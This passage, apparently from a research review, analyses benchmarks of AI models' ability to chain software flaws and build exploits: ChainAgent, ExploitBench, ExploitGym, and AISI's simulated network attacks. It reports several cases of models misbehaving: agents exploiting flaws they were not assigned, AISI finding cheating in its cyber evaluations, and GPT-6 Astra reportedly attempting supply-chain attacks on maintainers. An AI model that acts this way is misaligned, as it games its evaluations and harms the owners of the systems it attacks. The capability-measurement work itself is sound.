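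How much of ChainAgent's advantage over Codex comes from finding flaws and how much from linking them depends on the model. With GLM, ChainAgent identified almost four times as many links as Codex, but its link recall was slightly lower, so the whole advantage came from finding. With Qwen, the two harnesses found similar numbers of parts, and better linking accounted for more than half of ChainAgent's advantage. A special harness can therefore improve linking, but not for every model.

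The ranking of the models also depends on the harness. GLM and DeepSeek have practically the same link recall in Codex, but DeepSeek leads by 23 percentage points in ChainAgent.

ChainAgent also used about eight times as many tokens as Codex with Qwen and GLM, and about twice as many with DeepSeek. The study did not give Codex a matching token budget, so some of ChainAgent's lead may come from extra computing rather than the design of the harness. With GLM, however, ChainAgent found more parts but had no higher link recall, which suggests that extra computing does not improve linking by itself.

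These results don't measure progress over time, because the four models come from four developers and the study doesn't compare older and newer versions of the same model. The study also didn't test Mythos Preview or any other Claude model, so it can't confirm or contradict what Cloudflare saw. GPT-5.4's result is particularly hard to interpret because the model found so few parts. Even if each link were an independent trial, a score of 8 out of 18 would be compatible with a true link recall from about 25% to 66%.

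The two percentages are also hard to compare because they cover different sets of links, which may not be equally hard. Codex's 60% with DeepSeek is out of 70 links, and ChainAgent's 83% is out of 223. Flaws that are easy to find may also be easy to connect, so the system that found fewer parts may have had an easier test of linking. The opposite is also possible. Comparing the systems only on links whose ends both had found would remove this problem, but Wang and colleagues did not publish such a comparison.

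Link recall also doesn't count false links, so a system could score 100% by reporting every possible pair. Readers therefore need to see the share of reported links that are false as well. With DeepSeek, ChainAgent had higher recall than Codex, but 14% of the links it reported between real parts were false, against 5% for Codex. With Qwen, ChainAgent had both higher recall and a smaller share of false links, at 34% against 46%. The Qwen result is the study's clearest sign that a harness can improve linking itself.

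### Removing pieces of the harness

Wang and colleagues also ran five reduced versions of ChainAgent, all with the same DeepSeek model. Any difference between the versions must therefore come from the harness or from chance:

| Version of ChainAgent | Parts found, of 307 | Links identified, of those with both ends found | Link recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 129 | 185 of 223 | 83.0% |
| No hints on where to look for useful features | 113 | 152 of 177 | 85.9% |
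| No hints on where to look for flaws | 119 | 120 of 156 | 76.9% |
| Ignores intended features | 99 | 68 of 103 | 66.0% |
| Does not write out preconditions and gains | 79 | 12 of 54 | 22.2% |
| Finishes finding flaws before it starts linking | 86 | 13 of 61 | 21.3% |

The hints, drawn from the researchers' study of 386 published chains, mainly help the system find parts. Without the hints about intended features, ChainAgent identified 33 fewer links, yet its link recall rose slightly. A reader who saw only the number of links would wrongly conclude that linking had got worse.

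Writing out preconditions and gains matters far more for linking. Without this step, its central idea, ChainAgent's specialised harness found 79 parts, about as many as Codex, a general harness, found with the same model. But it identified only 12 of 54 links, while Codex identified 42 of 70. The model could clearly recognise more of these links, but whether it did depended on how the harness presented the parts and what it had the model record.

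The version that finished finding flaws before linking them tests whether an unfinished chain can guide the search. It could still look for useful features later, but it could not go back for a flaw that a chain needed. It correctly identified 79 flaws from which a path led to the goal, and the complete version identified 108. Only 50 flaws were found by both. The complete version found 58 that the other missed, which supports the idea that knowing what a chain lacks helps a system look in the right places. But it also missed 29 that the other found, so guiding the search this way can also lead a system to overlook useful flaws.

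In ChainAgent, the harness turns each missing piece into a search task and gives it to the model. The experiment therefore shows that this way of searching works, but not that models adopt it without being told to. Claims that models look for pieces because of their role in a chain need evidence that they do so unprompted.

The fall in link recall from 83.0% to 21.3% is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the system's inability to resume its search for flaws. That explains the missing parts but not the missing links between parts the system had found, because this version used the same method to match gains with preconditions.

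The order of the search may be responsible. When ChainAgent looks for a part that would satisfy a particular precondition, it keeps the part only if the code appears to satisfy it. It has therefore mostly recognised the link by the time it finds the part. A system that first collects flaws and compares them later has to recognise each link from two descriptions that it wrote separately. If this explanation is right, part of ChainAgent's 83% reflects how it came across the parts, and the figure would fall if someone gave it the same parts in a list. Finding and linking would then be less separate in practice than the formula for link recall implies.

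### What a graph built from the tools' own findings leaves out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their true graph may lack chains that every tool missed, which would make recall look better than it is. Suppose a system's parts have 100 true links among them. The system reports 60, other runs reveal 20 more, and nobody notices the last 20. The graph then contains 80 links, so the system scores 75% when its real link recall is 60%.

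The effect is strongest for parts that only one run found. No other run could have reported a link between two such parts, so if this run missed the link, it would enter the graph only if the researchers spotted it. The run could score close to 100% on these links even if it had missed many of them. Of the 129 parts that ChainAgent found with DeepSeek, 38 did not appear in its results with either of the other two models. The DeepSeek run's high link recall may therefore be partly due to missed links that never entered the graph.

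The same people also built ChainAgent, chose the measure and judged which links were real. But they checked each part with a demonstration or by reading the code, which is stronger evidence than another model's opinion, and they scored both harnesses against the same graph. An incomplete graph is unlikely to explain the largest differences, such as 185 of 223 against 12 of 54 with the same model, but smaller differences are less certain.

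An incomplete graph would be a greater problem for tracking progress. The scoring rules count a reported link between two real parts as false if the graph does not contain it. A newer model might report real links that every earlier system had missed, and those would count as errors until somebody checked them. Someone would need to recheck the graph with each new model, or a better linker could receive a worse score.

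## What exploit-building benchmarks show

The ChainAgent study separated linking flaws from finding them, but it left out the Claude models and did not compare newer models with older ones. Two benchmarks published in May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, fill part of that gap. In both, the model starts with a flaw that has already been found and fixed, so skill at finding flaws matters much less. To build a working exploit, the model has to draw exploit primitives from that flaw and combine them.

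### ExploitBench and its ladder of abilities

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) selects 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Edge and related browsers. Lee works at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley works there and at Bugcrowd, a security company. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each such flaw, even after it has published the fix, which gives some idea of how hard these exploits are to build.

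The agent receives a description of the flaw, V8's source code, the patch and debugging tools. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Every model gets three trials per flaw and gets credit for anything it achieves in any of them.

The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 abilities in five tiers. In the first tier, the agent only has to make V8 run the flawed code. In the second, it must trigger the flaw. In the third, it must build primitives that work inside V8's sandbox, which confines damage to one region of memory. In the fourth, it must access memory outside that region. In the fifth, it must take control of the program, with the final ability being to run code of its choice.

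A program checks each ability without a human or AI judge. To check memory reading, for example, it hides a random number in memory that the exploit should not be able to read, and tests whether the exploit returns that number. It repeats each check three times with a different memory layout. In the main runs, 429 submissions relied on a fixed address, and none earned credit for it.

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in the standard harness. The last column counts only full code execution.

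| Model | Runs flawed code | Triggers flaw | Primitives inside sandbox | Memory outside sandbox | Runs chosen code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
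| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic usually gives a higher figure for Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's account of both benchmarks, reports full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, including runs of a variant that urges models to continue. No other model achieved this in either variant, though GPT-5.5 did in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, on one flaw according to the paper and two according to the public leaderboard described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Bugcrowd has claimed that GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox about half the time, which doesn't match the paper's figure of 2 flaws out of 41.

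The lower tiers are weak evidence that an agent can combine primitives, because it may demonstrate each one in a separate submission. The third column therefore mostly shows which primitives a model could make. To run its own code, an agent has to submit a single script in which everything works together.

The table also allows a rough comparison of how often models got outside the sandbox once they had built primitives inside it. Mythos Preview built such primitives for 35 flaws and got outside for 21 of them, or 60%. The five other models that built them did so 54 times in total and got outside twice, or 4%. Mythos Preview was therefore better at both steps. If anything, the comparison understates its advantage at the second, because its 35 flaws probably include hard ones for which the other models never built primitives.

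Lee and Brumley think the other models needed more than extra time, because those models stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left. But the amount of computing in a turn varies. Some models wrote about three times as much per turn as others, and an average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $30 with Opus 4.7. Differences in the models' prices explain some of that gap. The benchmark gives models equal turns but not equal token budgets, so it doesn't rule out extra computing as part of the explanation.

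In one case, Mythos Preview exploited one of the flaws using a plan that Lee and the researcher who wrote the original exploit had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex to work reliably. Lee knew of no public description of the technique, so the model had probably not copied it.

The two accounts differ on who did the testing. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied computing credits but had "no involvement in the measurements themselves". Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. The second account seems more credible because it is more specific, and a company is unlikely to invent a role that makes its own result look less independent. Who ran the models matters less because the grading was automatic, so a false claim of success would fail the check in either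 case. Outsiders can't settle who ran them because Lee and Brumley published transcripts only for the models on general release.

### ExploitGym and the effect of defences

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers far more software but records less about each attempt. It contains 898 flaws that have since been patched: 520 from ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours and one attempt.

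To prove that it can run unauthorised code, the agent must retrieve a secret value that no permitted action would reveal. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. The attempt counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

Standard defences, such as address randomisation and V8's sandbox, are off by default. The researchers later turned them on and repeated the tasks each model had succeeded at.

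| Model | Obtained the secret value by any route | Used the assigned flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The last column is the most relevant to chains, because defences such as address randomisation make extra primitives necessary. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 1.3 to 1 with the defences off and by 2.1 to 1 with them on.

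A widening lead could mean that a model combines primitives better, or that it is slightly more reliable at every step. The lead also wasn't uniform. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 succeeded 22 times without defences and 8 times with them, compared with 12 and 3 for Mythos Preview. Researchers had already described some of the techniques the agents used to get past the defences, so knowledge of published methods may explain part of the difference between models.

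Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded less often than Opus 4.6, the model it replaced. The transcripts show that Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited.

Academic researchers designed ExploitGym, but its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, also led Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only a Claude model judged those runs. For the other models, a Claude model and an OpenAI model both judged, and people settled the two models' disagreements. According to the paper, Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts.

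Using a single judge probably made little difference. Human experts checked 58 exploits from various models and rejected 28. The Claude judge agreed with them on all but two, which it accepted even though they exploited the wrong flaw, so it wrongly accepted about 7% of the exploits the experts rejected. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should have been rejected. The count of 226 doesn't depend on a judge.

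### When the agent uses a different flaw

Mythos Preview obtained the secret value without using the assigned flaw 69 times, compared with 90 times for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Opus 4.6. Wang, Schiller and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that the agent usually came across a stronger flaw nearby while studying the assigned one, and switched to it. Less often, it concluded that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for a new one elsewhere in the program.

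The rarer pattern is some evidence that models search for parts because of what an attack needs. The agents were told to exploit a particular flaw, but when they couldn't use it, they looked for another. In ChainAgent, the harness turned each missing piece into a search task. But the agents in the rarer pattern were replacing a flaw, not looking for a second one to combine with it, so they didn't need to notice that two flaws fit together. Some may also have remembered flaws in old versions of the software instead of finding them.

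If an agent combined the assigned flaw with a second one it had found, the exploit would still trigger the assigned flaw, and the judge would presumably record an ordinary success. The 157 successes may therefore include some that link separate flaws, but someone would have to reread the transcripts to count them.

Other routes are as useful to an attacker as the intended one. When all routes are counted, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was only 8% (226 to 210), compared with 31% for the intended route alone. The tendency to use nearby, stronger flaws also suggests a limit on how often chains of minor flaws will matter in practice, since an agent that finds one serious flaw does not need to combine several weak ones.

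### The Firefox test and Epoch AI's index

Anthropic's earlier Firefox test has the same basic design as the two benchmarks. In that test, Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues also recorded 29 attempts in which Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, an intermediate step, without completing an exploit. ExploitBench shows in more detail where an older model stops. In the standard harness, Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, built primitives inside V8's sandbox for 12 flaws but never escaped the sandbox.

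The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many exploits as Opus 4.6 on Firefox, about 10 times as many on ExploitGym's assigned flaws, and about 6 times as many when exploits using other routes are also counted. When an older model scores close to zero, the ratio reflects that low score more than the newer model's gain.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index in June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, simulated networks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test on blockchain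 contracts. The index therefore adds little independent evidence to the results above. It does help explain why early testers saw little difference between the two models. Some had tested a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI also judged that the advance in building exploits was clear, but that the advance in finding flaws was uncertain. This comparison is relevant to whether linking has improved more than other skills. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws, but they were spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in computing credits from Anthropic. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one low-severity flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it searched better than earlier tools.

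This fits Cloudflare's report that other models found many of the same flaws and then stopped. However, the evidence on finding flaws differs in kind from the evidence on building exploits, because no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. Exploit-building also includes every step after finding a flaw, such as writing difficult code, so models could improve at it without getting better at linking flaws.

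### Scores since May

By September, ExploitBench had stopped being useful for comparing the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's newest model at the time, gives these results for recent systems:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not given | 28.4% |
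| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

On the same measure, Mythos Preview scores 17.5% on ExploitGym (157 successes), GPT-5.5 scores 13.4% (120) and GPT-5.4 scores 6.0% (54). OpenAI's models have gone from 6% to 42% within a year on the same set of flaws. Some of these flaws cannot be exploited at all. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% probably can be exploited with defences off, so Astra may have solved about two-thirds of the exploitable ones.

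The scores in these series aren't fully comparable. OpenAI tested its own models and reported the best score at any effort setting, so the later results may reflect more computing as well as better models. The ExploitBench percentages also can't be compared with the count of 18 flaws out of 41. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that Astra's score combines the abilities it demonstrated over five attempts per flaw, while the original paper used three attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 abilities, or 60%, on the public leaderboard, but scored 74.2% in an OpenAI comparison reported by Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*. A perfect score should still mean that Astra used every flaw to run its own code at least once, which no model came close to doing in May.

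All 41 flaws were public before these models came out, and OpenAI warns that earlier exposure to them may have raised the scores. It therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Part of Sol's drop from 78.5% probably comes from a difference in scoring, so the drop is weaker evidence of memorised answers than it looks. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution, whereas the ordinary ExploitBench score also gives credit for the lower tiers. Comparing the two models on the new set avoids that problem, and Astra succeeded about seven times as often as Sol.

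Irregular, a laboratory that evaluates models for AI developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra completed 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was smaller on short, separate tasks, many of which both models could already do. Better linking would explain the larger gap on long scenarios, but it might also come from improvements on individual steps that compound. In a scenario with five equally hard steps, raising the success rate at each step from 77% to 90% would raise the completion rate from 27% to 59%.

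### One serious flaw is not several minor ones

The primitives in these benchmarks are links in the sense used so far, and an agent that runs its own code has connected them. ExploitBench shows that models differ sharply in what they can do once they have the first primitives, and that the best models have improved quickly.

But as in Cloudflare's example, all the primitives can come from one flaw, which the benchmark specifies, so the agent doesn't have to pick a useful pair out of a hundred reported bugs. ExploitBench also gives the agent a list of the abilities it will check. This list is effectively an outline of the attack, and it may help in the same way that writing out preconditions and gains helped ChainAgent. A model that does well on the benchmark might therefore do worse without the list.

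Most of the flaws are also too serious to test a claim about minor ones. Epoch AI describes ExploitBench's 41 flaws as known or strongly suspected to allow full code execution. OpenAI's newer set consists of high-severity flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). ExploitGym is more mixed, with some flaws that may not be exploitable, but its results don't separate successes by severity. Even the top tier of ExploitBench ends with control of V8's process, roughly one browser tab. To reach the rest of the computer, an attacker would normally still need a way out of the browser's outer sandbox, the third part of the browser chain described earlier.

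The closest these tests have come to showing separate flaws being linked was an unplanned example, in which Astra found two unreported flaws while working on OpenAI's newer set and used them as part of an exploit chain. Campus Technology reports that in separate tests led by human experts, Astra combined several flaws it found in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. In both cases, Astra linked flaws and not just primitives. OpenAI is the source for both results, and the report does not give the severity of each flaw or an older model's result on the same task.

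Newer benchmarks are moving away from telling models which flaw to exploit. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on real devices, services and networks, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. To build a chain there, an agent has to find the flaws and work out how to link them, so its score again mixes the two skills.

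## What simulated network attacks show, and the effect of computing budget

In a cyber range, an AI agent starts on one machine of a simulated network and has to work out how to reach the others without being told which flaw to use. Sometimes it does this with a password it found much earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run such tests on models released over two years, so its results can show a trend as well as individual successes.

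### Two networks and a count of steps

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduced two ranges. The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent begins with access to the network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the corporate attack, then raised the estimate to 20 in later posts.

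*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, explains the scoring. A program checks how many of the 32 steps the agent has completed, and the score is the share completed. The agent is told when it has finished the whole attack but not when it has made partial progress, so it has to judge for itself whether, for example, a password it has found brings it closer to the goal.

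The steps vary widely in difficulty, so average step counts make unfinished attacks look closer to success than they are. In AISI's first comparison, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. The remaining ten steps would take the expert an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for each completed step.

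### Results from 2024 to July 2026

That first comparison covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each generation did better than the one before at the same token budget. On Cooling Tower, though, the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. The table gives results for The Last Ones, including later tests.

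| Model | Released | Token budget per run | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | 100 million | not given | 6 of 10 |
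| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100 million | not given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 100 million | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the corporate attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's overall average of 16.

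In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten runs are too few to rank these models with confidence. A score of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with about 26% to 88%, so chance could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

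The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so its failure was only weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that the most capable US models had reached an average of 28.5 steps, and that the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so refusals probably explain little of the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models. As of 26 October, AISI had listed no newer evaluation on its ranges.

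### How a larger budget can look like a better model

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success on its shorter security tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 10 to 20 million tokens helps about as much as going from 50 to 100 million. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 4.6 doublings and a little over 5 points per doubling.

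AISI found the same pattern on the ranges. Write *S*(*B*) for the average number of steps that a model completes with a budget of *B* million tokens. Then, approximately,

*S*(*B*) = *S*(10) + *b* × log₁₀(*B* / 10)

where *b* is the number of steps that a tenfold increase in budget adds. Opus 4.6 rose from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to about 16 at 100 million, so its *b* is about 6, and each doubling added nearly two steps.

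If a company had tested Opus 4.6 with 10 million tokens in February and Mythos Preview with 100 million in April, the average would have more than doubled, from 9.8 steps to 22. But about half of that increase, 6.2 of the 12.2 steps, would have come from the larger budget, because Opus 4.6 reaches 16 steps with 100 million tokens.

The other half of the gain, 6 steps, comes from the model itself, as shown by comparing the two models at 100 million tokens. The rise from GPT-4o's 1.7 steps to Opus 4.6's 9.8 also cannot come from a larger token budget, because both models had 10 million. The trend in the ranges is therefore real, but measuring its size requires comparing models at the same budget.

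If Opus 4.6 kept gaining at the same rate, it would match Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps at about a billion tokens, ten times AISI's largest budget. This extrapolation is risky because gains can level off. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off. They think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

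Budget can also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI calculates a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising one model's budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased its horizon on short security tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In February, AISI had estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sixfold increase like this one would take about a year.

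### Choosing an equal budget

Equal budgets can also mislead if they are too small. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who allowed only 10 million would record no complete attacks for GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview and might conclude that nothing had changed. Running ten separate attempts of 10 million tokens each would not solve this, even though they total 100 million, because each attempt would start from the beginning.

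Newer models also tend to make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper when each model had 50 million tokens than when each had 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models across a wide range of equal token budgets rather than at a single one.

AISI's comparison of models on 71 short security tasks, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, gives firmer evidence that the models themselves have improved. Newer models solved more tasks, more consistently and with fewer tokens. However, AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

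Two models given the same number of tokens can also use different amounts of computing, because one may need far more computation per token. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are a rough guide to computing because they include the seller's margin, but comparing the models at equal cost could rank them differently from comparing them at equal tokens.

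The harness affects how much a large budget helps. A run of 100 million tokens is far longer than a model can read at once, so AISI's harness replaces older parts of the record with a summary. If the summary omits a password, the agent may never connect that password with the machine it opens. AISI acknowledges that it cannot say precisely how much of this benefit comes from the harness and how much from the model, but it found that newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness.

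Any report of a rise in completed chains therefore needs to include the computing budget, because extra tokens can produce more complete chains even if the model is no better at linking. Cloudflare gave no figures for the computing each model used, so extra tokens might explain the results of its comparison. The cause matters less to defenders, since $85 is a small sum for many attackers.

### What a planted route can test

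CAISI notes that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. Experts built the network and placed its flaws in sequence, so a complete route always exists. An agent that keeps exploring and tries everything it finds will eventually reach the next step if it has the skill and enough tokens left. On a real network, the same persistence may fail because there may be no complete route to find.

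The agent still has to recognise some links, such as when a password found on one machine opens another. But the score records only how many steps the agent completed, not why it stopped. Each step also counts the same whether it uses a serious flaw, a minor one or a stolen password, so completing the range is not evidence that a model can build a serious attack from minor flaws alone.

Completing the 32-step attack on The Last Ones evidently does not require the ability to build difficult browser exploits. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, yet on ExploitBench it never ran code of its choice with any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so with 20 on average.

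AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short security tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. Long attacks therefore seem to require something that the short tasks don't measure. AISI warns that one cannot tell from the record of steps whether a model stalled because it lacked the security skill for a particular step or because it could not plan and act over such a long attack. Either problem could include a failure to recognise a link.

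A larger and more varied set of ranges would help separate these possibilities. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open test with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines. It distinguishes breaking into a web application from what the attacker does once inside, and compares six AI systems using the same prompts and budgets. Because the test is open, other researchers can rerun it with each new model, but its flaws and attack routes may also end up in training data.

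AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may therefore sometimes complete a step through a shortcut the designers did not intend, and only reading the transcript would reveal this.

### Defences that the ranges left out

The agent in The Last Ones starts inside a network that has no human defenders and no active security software to detect or block an attack. The test doesn't penalize the agent for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded from its April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to later ranges.

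These omissions favour agents that try many things. If each wrong password uses only a few tokens, trying them all makes sense. With a security team watching, the same behaviour could get the attack stopped at an early step. A larger token budget might then help less, because the agent would run out of time before using all its tokens.

Some evidence suggests that improvement on long attacks does not carry over to avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed far more long attack scenarios than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scored almost the same on evasion, at 52% and 51%. Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but its attacks failed against fully hardened ones.

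Real networks are not always well defended, however. Palo Alto Networks said in September that it had responded to an attack in which someone used frontier AI to breach a company's network in under ten hours, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Palo Alto Networks estimated that the breach would have taken several people about two weeks without AI. This is one case from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the article doesn't describe how well the victim's network was defended.

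### Where long attacks break down

Several studies have examined where agents stop. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often finished exploring a target or completed an early stage of the attack, but solved no challenges in one set of tests. Kimi K3 did better because it kept track of what it had gained, interpreted the output of its tools correctly and recovered when an approach failed. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, Kimi K3 did relevant research but never turned it into a verified attack.

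Ensign InfoSecurity, a security company, tested ten frontier models and published its results in August. The Straits Times reports that all ten broke into the test system, a step Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. Using a stolen password elsewhere requires a model to link it to another system, but a model that struggles at this stage may simply have failed to find a password.

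Shao and colleagues, whose August paper showed an older Gemini model failing mostly before it found the value it needed, also ran a test that separates failures to find information from failures to use it later. The agent had to find a secret, use it later at a protected part of the system, and then retrieve a result. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed four of five runs of the short version and two of five runs of the long one. It found the secret in all five long runs, but found the additional route that the long version required in only two, and in both of those it used the secret correctly. The other three runs failed because the model never found the route, not because it forgot the secret.

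The same study gives some evidence that length alone is not the obstacle. Its main experiment required 2, 8 or 20 actions between seeing a value and using it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from the same generation as Flash, completed all 15 runs, five at each length. In another task, both models switched to a working alternative whenever their preferred approach failed, and they completed all 30 runs. These tasks are much shorter than a 32-step attack and use older models, so they don't show whether newer agents would persist equally well in a large range.

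Agents also need to persist with the right approaches. In a further test, the agents' preferred approach gave an unclear result on the first try, and in one version a second try would have worked. The agents generally abandoned the approach after the first result. This did little harm because another route was available, and they completed 18 of the 20 runs. On a network with only one planted route, giving up so soon could end the attack.

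### Why agents fall for decoys

Defenders can exploit an agent's search for links by planting decoys, such as false login details that alert the security team when someone uses them. Horizon3, a security company, reported in June that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Some models fell for them more than 90% of the time. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, attributes this to training on public security data, which teaches models to expect useful information in certain kinds of files.

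An agent that takes a decoy may still have recognised a link. The false password appears to meet the precondition for entering another machine, so the agent makes the connection the defender intended, with no reason to doubt the password. Agents may acquire, or at least keep, the habit of trying every credential because many tests reward it and never penalise them for raising an alarm. If so, training or testing models on networks that contain decoys could make them more cautious.

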